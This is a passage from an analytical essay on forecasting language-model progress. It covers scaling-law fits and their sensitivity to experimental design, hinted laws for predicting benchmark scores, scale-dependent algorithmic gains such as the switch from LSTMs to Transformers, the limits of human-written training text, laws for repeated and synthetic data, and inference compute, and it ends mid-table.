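The forecast covered a 300-fold increase in training compute, which takes about three and a half years at the recent growth rate of about fivefold a year. A developer that kept the same recipe could in principle forecast its loss that far ahead. However, Grok 4 used about 5,000 times as much compute as the largest Delphi model, so the result is not direct evidence about current frontier systems.

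Marin then made the same kind of prediction for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) describes a model with 129 billion parameters, of which 16 billion are active at a time. The team registered a predicted loss of 2.252 before training, and the finished model's loss was lower.

### How the fit depends on researchers' choices

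Delphi's small runs produced a good law, but other sets of small runs may not. McLeish and colleagues deliberately trained models with unusual shapes, some wide and shallow, others narrow and deep. Their 22 models had between 50 million and 2 billion parameters, and they saved more than 4,000 checkpoints, or copies of the models at different stages of training. They then fitted scaling laws to various subsets.

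The exponent a, which governs how fast model size should grow with compute, depended heavily on the data and fitting method used. One method gave 0.46 using all the main data, 0.50 using only the first 100 billion tokens of each run, and 0.80 using only the part after 120 billion. Adding a final stage in which the learning rate falls to zero gave 0.60. A different method, fitting the Chinchilla formula directly, gave 0.70 on all the main data and was less sensitive to the choice of checkpoints. If compute grows a thousandfold, the recommended model becomes 24 times as large with an exponent of 0.46 and about 250 times as large with 0.80.

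This disagreement is a limited problem for forecasting, because small changes to the division of compute hardly affect loss near the optimum. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, a 40-billion-parameter model trained with Chinchilla's compute would have a loss of 1.977 instead of 1.974. Small errors in the data can therefore move the apparent optimum a long way, but a developer who chooses a somewhat wrong model size gets only slightly higher loss. The disagreement becomes serious when developers extrapolate so far that the recommended models differ in size by a factor of ten.

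Another problem arises when researchers train all their small models with the same number of tokens per parameter. Suppose α and β are both 0.35 and every run uses 20 tokens per parameter. The formula then reduces to E + (A + B/20^0.35)/N^0.35, so researchers can estimate only the sum in brackets, not A and B separately. Setting A to 400 and B to 1,141 gives a sum of 800, and so does setting A to 700 and B to 285. The two formulas predict the same loss at every model size as long as the ratio stays at 20. For a billion-parameter model trained on 200 tokens per parameter, their predictions differ by 0.12, as much as the two Chinchilla fits differ in their floors.

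Real exponents are not exactly equal, but they are close enough that fitting a scaling law to a narrow range of tokens-per-parameter ratios can make its predictions worse. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by training about 1,900 small models in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*. They compared a narrow design, with twelve ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter, to a broad design that varied model size and data independently. Fits from the broad design predicted the losses of other models better in 97.3% of 1,500 comparisons, with a typical error of 0.156 compared with 0.237 for the narrow design. On Wikipedia text, the estimate of *a* was 0.36 with the narrow design and 0.68 with the broad one.

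The narrower design had fitted its own training data better, so a close fit again did not guarantee a good forecast. Kricheli and colleagues also checked 24 published sets of experiments. Thirteen failed their test for adequate variety, but Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments passed.

It isn't clear how much this matters for large models. Kricheli and colleagues trained models with at most 77 million parameters. When they analysed ten public collections of training results, some with models above a billion parameters, the more varied subsets did better in only half the comparisons. The mathematical problem does not depend on scale, but its practical effect may be smaller where the runs already cover several ratios. The problem is most likely to affect forecasts for developers who train a small model on far more data than is optimal under the Chinchilla law. Many have reason to do so because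 a smaller model is cheaper to run.

### From loss to task performance

*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) points out that lower loss does not reliably improve task performance. Forecasters would therefore prefer to predict benchmark scores directly, but the small models may all score close to zero on difficult benchmarks.

Scores near zero contain almost no information about how accuracy will change with compute. Forecasters usually assume that accuracy follows an S-shaped curve as compute increases. Suppose one model solves 1 problem in 1,000, and a model with ten times the compute solves 2. Extending an S-curve through these points to a model with a thousand times the compute of the second gives a forecast of 1.6% accuracy. If the second model had solved 4 problems instead of 2, which could easily happen by luck, the forecast would have been 21%.

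Real forecasts can be off by even more. Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted a standard S-curve to the results of the two smallest Qwen2.5 models on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. The curve predicted that the 32-billion-parameter model would solve nearly all the problems, but the model solved 12%.

They address this by giving the small models hints. One method gives the model the first part of a worked solution. Another gives it the whole solution with some of the words hidden. A third combines the model's next-token probabilities with those of a stronger model that has access to the answer. In each case, the researchers can adjust the amount of help from none to a great deal.

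With enough help, even weak models solve some problems. Their accuracy also rises smoothly with the amount of help, and extra help has roughly the same effect as extra scale. Van Adrichem and colleagues describe both effects with a single formula, which in its simplest form is

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₁S + b₂H + b₃))

where S is the logarithm of compute or parameter count, H is the amount of help, and b₁, b₂ and b₃ are fitted constants. The full version adds a minimum and a maximum accuracy. After fitting it to small models with various amounts of help, the researchers set H to zero and S to the scale of the large model.

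They tested this on Delphi with GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level maths problems. The largest Delphi model scored 25.9%. Fitted only to models trained with at most 10^20 FLOP, a thousandth of the largest model's compute, the hinted law predicted this score to within 3 percentage points. A standard law fitted to the same models gave a prediction 13 points too low, and adding models trained with up to 10^22 FLOP only reduced the error to 12 points. Across Delphi and several families of released models, hints reduced the median error on GSM8K, AIME and Humanity's Last Exam from 21 points to 4.3.

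That comparison somewhat favours the new method, because Van Adrichem and colleagues left out cases where every model already scored above zero, and those cases give standard laws the most information. The 21-point error is typical of difficult cases, not of all forecasts.

The Delphi forecasts also needed repeated training runs. Models trained from different random starting points can score noticeably differently, so the researchers averaged several runs for most levels of compute. With only one run at each level, the mean error was 10.2 points instead of 3.3. The method also requires worked solutions. Delphi was the only model family in the study designed for scaling experiments with a single data recipe.

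Researchers disagree about how reliable direct forecasts are without hints. Van Adrichem and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Lourie and colleagues (separate from the Lourie group's work on hyperparameters) as evidence that scaling laws for benchmark accuracy are often unreliable. By contrast, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, from December 2025, found that if the ratio of tokens to parameters is fixed, a formula with only two constants accurately describes how benchmark scores change with compute. The experiments included models with up to 17 billion parameters and up to 350 billion training tokens.

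These findings conflict less than they first appear to. According to van Adrichem and colleagues, the more optimistic approach fits only models that already score above chance. A forecaster may well predict the next scores accurately from a few on the rising part of the curve, but usually can't from scores near zero alone. The harder case matters more to anyone who wants advance warning of a new ability.

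Another solution is to predict a measure that improves sooner than the score. The Marin team first forecasts the probability that a model gives to the correct answer. Marin notes that this probability improves in Delphi even below about 10^21 FLOP, where Delphi's scores stay near chance. The team then converts the forecast probability into a score using results from other developers' models. This conversion assumes that a given probability leads to the same score in Delphi as in models built with other recipes.

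Hu and colleagues go further with a 2026 method called neural neural scaling laws. According to Kricheli and colleagues, it replaces fitted formulas with a neural network trained to extrapolate from a model's checkpoints. The network can in principle learn irregular patterns that no simple curve would capture. But it learns them from past training runs, so, like a formula, it is less reliable when a new run is unlike the old ones.

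### What happens when the recipe changes

All these forecasts assume that the large model follows the same recipe as the models used to predict its performance. When developers change the recipe, they generally have to re-estimate at least some of the constants.

Some constants in a scaling law seem to carry over to new kinds of models better than others. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fitted the Chinchilla formula to diffusion models, which generate text by refining many tokens at once instead of producing them one at a time. As in Chinchilla, model size and data should grow at the same rate as each other. But for the same compute, the best diffusion model needs between 2.2 and 6.7 times as much data and correspondingly fewer parameters. A forecaster who relied on the old constants would therefore have recommended a model that was too large and trained on too little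 data.

The effect of changing the data can also be partly predictable. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) compared models trained with equal compute on different datasets and found that a simple formula converts one model's loss into another's. The formula still worked well at 20 times the largest amount of compute used to fit it. A developer with a good scaling law for one dataset can therefore adapt it to another, after running enough experiments on the new dataset to estimate the conversion.

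A forecast of pretraining loss does not cover how much later stages of training can change performance. *Delphi-25B-SimpleRL-Math* reports that the 25-billion-parameter Delphi model's success rate on difficult competition maths rose from about 4% to about 29% during reinforcement learning. Some of that gain may be specific to the problems the model trained on, but nobody could have calculated the gain from the scaling law that accurately predicted its loss.

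Developers usually adopt a new recipe only when it works better than the old one. A scaling law for today's recipe is therefore a cautious forecast, provided that developers can still get the compute and data it assumes. It indicates roughly how good future models will be if nobody finds a better recipe. How far they exceed that level depends on discoveries that can't be predicted from the small runs.

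Even a modest discovery can change the loss by more than the error in a good forecast. Chinchilla used roughly the same compute as Gopher but balanced parameters and data differently, which required no new architecture. By the refitted formula, this lowered the loss by about 0.026, around six times the error in Marin's forecast for Delphi.

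## Why the gain from a design change depends on scale and on other choices

Researchers usually describe an improvement like Chinchilla's by how much compute it saves. If a new method matches the old one's performance with a third of the training compute, its compute-equivalent gain is 3. A forecaster can apply that number to larger models, or multiply it by the gains from other improvements, only if it stays the same when the scale and other design choices change. Premise 3 of the argument is that the gain often changes with them.

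### How a gain can grow with compute

Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain as a function of compute, f(C), instead of a single number. If a developer trains a model with the old method and compute C, the new method needs C/f(C) compute to match that model's performance.

Suppose the old recipe's loss, after subtracting the irreducible loss, is aC^−p, and the new recipe's is bC^−q. On a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes, each recipe appears as a straight line, and a larger exponent makes the line steeper. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the compute that the new recipe needs gives

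f(C) = (a/b)^(1/q) × C^(1 − p/q)

If p and q are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. The new line is parallel to the old one and lies below it. If q is larger than p, the lines move apart and the gain grows as compute increases.

The table compares two invented recipes with an old recipe whose exponent is 0.07. Recipe A has the same exponent and halves the compute required at every scale. Recipe B has an exponent of 0.10, but it outperforms the old recipe only above 10^18 FLOP. A gain below 1 means the new recipe needs more compute than the old one.

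| Compute used by the old recipe (FLOP) | Gain from recipe A | Gain from recipe B |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 10^18 | 2 | 1 |
| 10^20 | 2 | 4 |
| 10^22 | 2 | 16 |
| 10^24 | 2 | 63 |

A developer who tested both recipes at 10^16 FLOP would find that B needs four times as much compute to match the recipe it was meant to replace, and would probably drop B. Beyond about 10^19 FLOP, however, B is better. Recipe B is an extreme case of a scale-dependent improvement, one whose gain varies with training compute.

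### Why separate gains do not multiply

To find out which inventions had made training more efficient, Gundlach and colleagues started with a modern Transformer of only 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one component at a time with an older version, retuned the learning rate, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

Most of the gains were less than twofold. The largest of these, 1.87x, came from applying normalisation before each layer's main operation instead of after it. Normalisation keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range. A newer optimiser, the rule that turns errors into changes to the parameters, gave 1.67x. A better way of encoding word order gave 1.44x, and a newer activation function, the simple non-linear operation inside each layer, gave 1.17x. Changing the learning-rate schedule made less than a 5% difference.

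Four of these changes separate an early Transformer from a modern one: the normalisation, the word-order encoding, the activation function and the schedule. Multiplying their separate gains predicts a combined gain of 3.55x, but the researchers measured only 1.33x when they reversed all four at once. When they also included the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, the predicted gain was 21.7x and the measured gain was 7.9x. The predicted gain is about 2.7 times the measured gain in both cases, so the overestimate seems to come almost entirely from the four changes.

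Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T because its other parts don't suit the engine. Similarly, swapping one old component into a modern network may exaggerate how much the modern component contributed.

The size of the shortfall is uncertain. The combined gains above come from curves fitted to many training runs. If the researchers used individual runs instead, the gain from the four changes would be 2.7x, much closer to the predicted 3.55x, but the gain over the LSTM would be 5.9x, even further below 21.7x.

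Data and model design seem to interact less. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models by pairing publicly known model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years, then scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Adding a fixed number of points for each recipe to a fixed number for each dataset accounted for 88% of the variation in scores. They concluded that improvements in data and in model recipes are mostly independent.

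The compute savings from better data and better model recipes don't multiply. At 10^19 FLOP, better data gave a 12.0x gain and better model recipes gave 3.7x, which would make 44x if multiplied. The measured joint gain of 1.57x a year compounds to only about 15x over the six years studied. A forecaster who multiplies published gains is therefore likely to overestimate their combined effect.

A developer can still improve a design one choice at a time when gains shrink, but this can fail when the best option for one component depends on the others. Gundlach and colleagues note that the Adam optimiser makes Transformers more efficient, yet most of the best LSTMs used other optimisers. A developer who had chosen an optimiser for LSTMs would have had to choose again when switching to Transformers.

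### From LSTMs to Transformers

Gundlach and colleagues tested whether gains grow with scale by training a modern Transformer, an early-style Transformer and an LSTM at a range of sizes, tuning the learning rate separately for each. They assumed an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a straight line to the best results at each level of compute.

The exponents were 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the early one and 0.067 for the LSTM. The two Transformer lines are nearly parallel, so the improvements since 2017 would save a similar share of compute at any scale. The LSTM's line is much flatter. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4.

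These figures agree with the formula for f(C). With exponents of 0.067 and 0.093, the gain is proportional to C^0.28, so it grows 1.9-fold each time the LSTM's compute increases tenfold. The LSTM needs about 100 times as much compute to lower its loss from 5.3 to 4.4, so the gain should grow from 7.9 to roughly 29 (7.9 × 1.9 × 1.9).

The researchers then extended the lines to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical amount for a notable model in 2023. At that scale they estimate a gain of 352x from replacing LSTMs with Transformers and another 3.7x from rebalancing parameters and data as the Chinchilla law recommends. All the other improvements they counted contribute 2.6x, which brings the total to about 3,360x. Because these gains multiply, the fair way to divide the credit is by their logarithms, which attributes 88% to the two scale-dependent changes. A developer that had stayed at 10^16 FLOP would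 have gained only about 20x in total.

The total of 3,360x is very uncertain. All the models had fewer than 30 million parameters, and the largest runs used roughly 10^17 FLOP, so the estimate extends the lines over about five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI criticised an earlier version of the work for extrapolating just as far, pointing out that the scale dependence might itself change at larger scales.

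Gundlach and colleagues' own checks show how much the total gain depends on the gap between the two exponents. If they keep the measured losses at 10^16 FLOP but make the gap 25% smaller or larger, the total ranges from 485x to 35,860x. The version they presented at a conference in 2026 gave a total of 6,930x, twice the current figure. The finding that two changes account for most of the gain held in all these checks, so it is more reliable than the total.

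The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that similar effort might have improved their LSTM. They chose the kind of LSTM that developers had before Transformers and excluded later versions. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) tested one of these later versions with between 80 million and 7 billion parameters, and found that it consistently reached a lower loss than Transformers for the same compute. The flat line may therefore not apply to all later versions of the LSTM.

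Other evidence suggests the scale-dependent share could be even larger. Gundlach and colleagues treat the mixture-of-experts design as a constant 2x improvement. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two higher estimates, 7x at 10^22 FLOP in one study and 20x at 10^20 FLOP in the other. The estimates differ widely, but within each study the gain increases with compute.

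### How the rate of progress depends on the reference

If the gain from a design change grows with compute, the measured rate of progress depends on which older method researchers compare new models with. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers of the same design, each trained with more compute than the last. The models' efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, but they are always twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, so the rate of progress measured against that Transformer is zero.

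Both figures are correct, and nobody in the example has invented anything after the first model. The 63% comes entirely from training with more compute, because the Transformer's line is steeper than the LSTM's. A study that compares today's models with a reference from 2012 will count this as steady algorithmic progress, even though developers who already use Transformers can't gain more from the switch.

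Discovery may therefore be much less steady than the measured trend. By Gundlach and colleagues' figures, a single architecture change produced 72% of the gain in logarithmic terms, and its benefit arrived over many years as compute increased. This gives less reason to expect that thousands of small, independent discoveries will average out into a predictable trend, at least for this part of AI progress.

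### Whether architecture or data sets the exponent

Several studies have found that changing the architecture hardly affects the exponent. For *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues trained LSTMs and a related design called recurrent highway networks on up to 40% of a billion-word dataset. Every model's loss fell as a power of the amount of data, with almost exactly the same exponent, 0.066. Changing the depth or the optimiser raised or lowered the loss but did not noticeably change the exponent. They concluded that researchers should be able to compare architectures on small datasets and expect the same relative gains on large ones.

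In *Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (2022), Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for machine translation, using up to 512 million sentence pairs. The same exponent, 0.285, fitted a standard Transformer, a Transformer that processed a single combined sequence, and a hybrid that produced its translations with an LSTM. When data was the main constraint, the hybrid needed only about 8% more data than the standard Transformer to reach the same loss, by their formula, and this percentage did not change with scale.

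Changing the data sometimes made a larger difference. Filtering out poor translations barely changed the exponent, but it fell from about 0.28 to about 0.19 when Bansal and colleagues replaced the human-written English sentences with machine translations of the German ones. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) compared more than 6,000 saved models and found that the training data largely determined how loss on one dataset related to loss on another, while two very different architectures showed almost the same relationship. That relationship doesn't involve compute, however, so two architectures could share it even if one needed far more compute to reach a given loss.

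Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, offer a reason why data might determine the exponent. Their theory applies when a model is short of training data but not of parameters or compute. It uses two properties of a text collection that researchers can measure:

- Uncertainty about the next token falls as a model takes more of the preceding text into account. With n previous tokens, the uncertainty that further context could still remove is proportional to n^−γ.
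- The statistical link between two tokens gets weaker with the distance between them. At a distance of n tokens, its strength is proportional to n^−β.

In a dataset of D tokens, random noise has a size of about D^(−1/2). A model can learn from a link between tokens n apart only if the link is stronger than this noise. Link strength falls as n^−β, so the longest useful distance is proportional to D^(1/(2β)). The loss above its floor falls as n^−γ when the model can use links up to distance n, so it falls with dataset size as D^(−γ/(2β)), an exponent that contains no term for the architecture.

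For TinyStories, a collection of short machine-written stories, Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ as 0.325 and β as 0.88, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.185. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141. Transformers of more than one design, trained from scratch, improved at close to the predicted rates. The match is impressive because the researchers did not fit any constant to the learning curves.

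If the theory holds generally, architecture matters less for long-run performance than the size of the design space suggests. A better architecture could still reduce the compute needed by a large constant factor, and Cagnetta and colleagues expect such factors to vary, perhaps substantially. But at the recent growth rate of fivefold a year, compute grows by 10x in less than a year and a half, which would match a constant 10x reduction. Tests on small models would also be a good guide to large ones, as Hestness and colleagues hoped.

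The theory does not cover every architecture. It assumes that a network quickly learns to use all the text within the useful distance, which shallow networks fail to do. In artificial languages with a simple nested structure, convolutional networks, a design best known from image recognition, learn faster than Transformers. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that there may be undiscovered architectures with larger exponents for real language too. They tested the theory only where the useful distance was a few tens of tokens, but leading models can take in more than 100,000.

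None of this evidence directly contradicts the LSTM result. Bansal and colleagues' hybrid kept half of the Transformer, and they warned that their finding might not extend to very different architectures. Hestness and colleagues' language models were all recurrent, like the LSTM. More importantly, these studies measured how loss falls with data, while Gundlach and colleagues measured how it falls with compute. Two architectures can improve at the same rate with data but at different rates with compute if one needs a larger increase in model size for the same increase in data.

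Hestness and colleagues' results include a mild example. The best model size grew as the 0.69th power of the amount of data for a two-layer LSTM and as the 0.78th power for a four-layer LSTM. Because training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times data, the data exponent of 0.066 that both models share translates into a compute exponent of about 0.039 for the two-layer model and 0.037 for the four-layer model.

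The best recent evidence that architecture can change the compute exponent comes from Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*. They made a Transformer deeper partway through training, on the theory that networks learn simple patterns early and need depth only later. To rule out differences in tuning, they found the best way to scale each architecture separately. The growing model needed 1.55 times less compute than a standard Transformer at 10^20 FLOP and 1.8 times less at 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP. At the larger scale, a 7.4-billion-parameter model matched the loss they had predicted from smaller runs.

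They project a gain of 2.7x at 10^25 FLOP. The gain would then grow by about 12% with each tenfold increase in compute, which is very small compared with the effect of replacing LSTMs. But these experiments used thousands of times more compute than Gundlach and colleagues' did. *Coupled Scaling* (Wang, 2026) lists further cases on both sides. For instance, building physical symmetries into the architecture changes the exponents in models that predict the forces between atoms.

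The evidence mostly suggests that the scaling lines for different optimisers are parallel. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys published scaling exponents, and in one of the studies it covers, they range only from 0.049 to 0.051 across optimisers. Gundlach and colleagues also found little difference in slope between two optimisers.

The gain from better data can also depend on scale, and sometimes it shrinks or reverses as models grow. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the training data helps small models but eventually harms large ones. Patel and Han suspect that better data helps large models less, because they have more capacity to spare for poor text. The 12.0x gain they measured from better data could therefore be smaller at the frontier.

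Most changes to a Transformer therefore seem to shift the line without changing its slope much, and the data explains much of the slope. But premise 3 requires only a few changes that do alter the slope. The LSTM result suggests that one such change can matter more than all the ordinary improvements combined, if it starts early enough and compute grows far enough.

### What frequent measurement can correct

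Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that scale dependence probably does not mislead AI companies themselves much. The essay discusses whether AI systems that do AI research could cause very rapid progress while the supply of computing hardware stays roughly fixed. If past efficiency gains came mainly from growing compute, estimates based on them would overstate the chance of such progress.

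Davidson agrees that the bias exists but argues that its size depends on how much compute grows between measurements. In a made-up example, a company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and with 3 × 10^25 FLOP a year later, using better methods. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so the company calculates a gain of about 3x. To remove the effect of growing compute, it should train a model with the new methods and only 10^25 FLOP. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5x, so the first method overstates progress slightly.

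Comparing new methods with recent ones every few months removes most of the bias even for the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, the most scale-dependent change researchers have measured. With the fitted exponents and compute growing fivefold a year, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM would increase by about 87% in a year but only 17% in three months. Once a company had adopted the Transformer, later measurements would use it as the reference, so the growing gap with the LSTM would no longer bias them.

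Davidson is guessing about how companies measure progress, and calls on them to publish the data that would settle the question. Forecasters outside the companies mostly have to rely on public models released years apart, where the bias is largest. Even frequent measurement can't show whether developers would have found the same improvements without more compute. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method may look unremarkable until someone tests it at large scale, so a shortage of compute could prevent its discovery as well as limit its benefits.

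### What a forecaster should do differently

A disappointing small test is weak evidence against a new kind of architecture, because the architecture's value depends on whether its gain rises or falls as compute increases, which is hard to measure. If a gain increases by 12% with each tenfold increase in compute, as in Chen and colleagues' projection, then experiments covering a hundredfold range would show it rising by only about a quarter. Tuning one recipe slightly better than the other could hide an increase of that size or produce a false one. Small tests are therefore more reliable for minor refinements than for the rare changes that could alter the long-run trend.

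Algorithmic progress may also not continue at its past rate if compute growth slows. In Gundlach and colleagues' example, efficiency relative to the LSTM rises by 63% a year because compute grows roughly fourfold a year. If compute only doubled each year, the same relationship would give about 27%, even if researchers made discoveries just as often. A forecast that treated compute and algorithms as independent trends would then be too high.

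Forethought argues that the error could also go the other way. If different improvements become worth using at each new range of compute, the next range might contain better ones than the last, and past rates of progress would be of little use for predicting how much better. Developers can look for these improvements only by training at that scale, so the uncertainty remains until they have enough compute.

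## Limits of data and returns to more computation at inference

More training compute helps only if developers have enough data to train on. People who expect a plateau often argue that human-written text is about to run out. Others often reply that models can keep improving by doing more computation each time they answer a question.

### How much human text is left

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the usable stock of public human-written text is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate excludes text too poor to train on and accounts for models training on the same text several times. They projected with 80% confidence that language models would use all of it between 2026 and 2032.

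Epoch AI gave the same range for the stock in *AI in 2030*, and found that the training datasets of leading language models were growing by a factor of 2.7 a year. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) reports that typical datasets now contain between 200 billion and 20 trillion tokens. At that growth rate, a developer starting from 20 trillion would reach 100 trillion in 1.6 years, 300 trillion in 2.7 years and 1,000 trillion in 3.9 years. A tenfold uncertainty about the stock therefore changes the date when the developer's dataset would match it by only 2.3 years.

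The date when text runs out also depends on how developers train their models. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that if developers follow the Chinchilla law, there is enough text for a training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, a size the researchers expected runs to reach in 2028. If developers use five times as much data per parameter, to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run, the text runs out by 2027.

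The estimate has changed a great deal since 2022, when the same group predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages can train better models than curated collections of books and scientific papers, which raised the estimated stock fivefold. They also found that models can train on the same text several times with little harm, which raised it by another factor of two to five. Both increases came from exploring the design space rather than from new text, and the 2022 forecast had assumed that developers would keep selecting and using data as before.

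Running out of text would not stop progress at once, because developers could still train larger models on the same data. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this could match the gains from up to about 100 times more compute before performance levelled off. A dataset of 300 trillion tokens would already remove most of the loss that more text could remove. In the refitted Chinchilla formula, it leaves a data term of 0.011, compared with 0.075 for Chinchilla's own dataset.

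### What repeated text is worth

A formula from 2023, in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, treats each repetition of a dataset as worth a little less than the one before. The total value of the repeats approaches a ceiling, which is a fixed multiple of the original dataset. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, found that the ceiling depends on the model. They trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters and fitted this version of the Chinchilla formula:

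L = E + A/N^α + B/(D + ηD′)^β

D is the number of fresh tokens, D′ is the number of repeated tokens, and η is how much a repeated token is worth compared with a fresh one. If r is D′ divided by D, which is the number of extra passes through the data, then

η = (R/r) × (1 − e^(−r/R))

R is the ceiling. However many extra passes the model makes, they are never worth more than R times the original dataset. The ceiling falls as models get larger and as they have more fresh data per parameter:

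R = K × (D/N)^−0.42 × N^−0.41

where the natural logarithm of K is 10.93.

For a model with 600 million parameters and 12 billion fresh tokens, R is about 4. Three extra passes add 36 billion repeated tokens, which are worth about 25 billion fresh ones. Even unlimited passes would be worth only about 48 billion, or 4 times the original data. With the same amount of data per parameter, R is about 14 for a model with 30 million parameters and would be about 0.6 for one with 70 billion. Repetition could then never help the largest model as much as doubling its dataset with fresh tokens. The figure of 0.6 is less reliable than the downward trend, because that model is more than 100 times as large as any in the experiments and the fitted constants have wide error margins.

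Repeating training data too many times can make a model worse. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), researchers trained models with 300 million parameters on only 200 million tokens. Repeating the data lowered the loss at first, but the loss eventually rose because the models overfitted. They learned peculiarities of their training text that did not help with new text. Neither the 2023 formula nor the one from Qin and colleagues can describe such a rise.

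Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, add a penalty for overfitting. The simplest version of their law is

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is now the number of repeats, and P is a fitted constant. Repeated tokens count in full in the data term, but every repeat adds to the penalty, which is largest for a big model with little data. A more flexible penalty with four constants fits better.

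The researchers tested that version by training the models that different laws predicted would perform best with the same resources. For 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP, the ordinary Chinchilla law, which counts repeated tokens as new, gave an optimum of 700 million parameters and ten passes over the data. The new law gave 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, and that model's loss was 0.14 lower.

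Scarce data also changes which training settings work best. Lovelace and colleagues tested weight decay, which pulls a model's parameters towards zero during training. They found that ten times the usual strength made models worse when every token was new, but reduced the overfitting penalty by about 70%. With 250 million unique tokens and 10^19 FLOP, the stronger setting lowered the loss by 0.13. This is another interaction of the kind described in premise 3, and it means that a developer who tuned weight decay when text was plentiful would have to tune it again when text ran short.

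Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, propose a law in which overfitting depends on model size and the number of unique examples, but not on the number of passes over the data. They compared it with earlier laws in 18 tests of how well each predicted the results of larger runs or runs with more data, and their law had the lowest typical error in 16.

These laws give different predictions for training on a fixed dataset with unlimited compute. With more passes over the data, loss levels off according to Qin and colleagues but eventually rises according to Lovelace and colleagues. Bryant and Liu's law implies that beyond a certain size, larger models do worse however long they train. Some of the difference comes from methods, since Bryant and Liu use the lowest loss at any point in a run and Lovelace and colleagues use the loss at the end. Under all three laws, a fixed recipe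 and a fixed dataset lead to a plateau above the irreducible loss, though the laws differ on how soon it comes. Most of the language models they are based on had at most a few billion parameters.

### What synthetic data can add

Instead of repeating a document, developers can have a model rewrite it. Qin and colleagues used a model with 1.7 billion parameters to turn each document into up to 16 new ones, such as lists of questions or tables. At 20 fresh tokens per parameter, rewriting had a greater maximum benefit than repetition for models below about 50 million parameters, but a smaller one above about 190 million. Extrapolating from these results, they expect this kind of rewriting to be ineffective for models with 7 billion parameters or more. They tested only one rewriting model, and a better one might produce text that helps large models more.

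Qin and colleagues cite more encouraging results. Maini and colleagues found that rephrasing web pages made pretraining about three times as fast, and Kang and colleagues reported a speed-up of five to ten times when about 30% of the training data was rephrased text. These findings are compatible with a low ceiling, because a model can reach a given loss much sooner without being able to reach a much lower one.

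Synthetic data is more useful when something other than the model can check it. If a model writes many solutions to a programming problem and automatic tests show which ones work, the tests add information that was not in the original text. Epoch AI cites an estimate that DeepSeek R1's reasoning training used tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems and answers but generated trillions of tokens for the model to learn from. The supply of human text may therefore matter much less than it did in mathematics and programming.

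It isn't clear how far this extends to subjects without automatic checks. Another model can act as the judge, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. Epoch AI also suggests that images, audio and video could expand the stock of data tenfold or more, enough for another 2.3 years at the recent growth rate. That assumes a token of video is as useful as a token of text, which nobody has shown.

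Developers will probably use up most public human text within a few years, but this is weak evidence that AI performance will plateau then. It would be much stronger if developers had to keep their current training methods and data choices. Better data selection has already expanded the stock of usable text once and accounts for a large share of measured progress in training efficiency.

### Longer reasoning, tools and repeated attempts

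Developers can also improve a model's answers without changing the model, by using more compute at inference. One way is to let the model reason for longer. It writes out intermediate steps, and each step becomes part of the input for the next, so it can break a problem down or detect a mistake. Another is to give it tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. The model takes in each result before continuing, so it can use facts it never learned and exact answers to calculations it might otherwise get wrong.

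A third way is to let the model attempt the same problem many times. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, a paper from 2025, analysed up to 10,000 attempts by each of seven small models at 128 problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark. They counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. The average success rate then follows a power law in the number of attempts, k:

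−log(average success rate) ≈ a × k^−b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the benchmark. In the made-up example below, b is 0.3 and the model solves 5% of problems with one attempt, so a is about 3.

| Attempts per problem | −log(average success rate) | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 5% |
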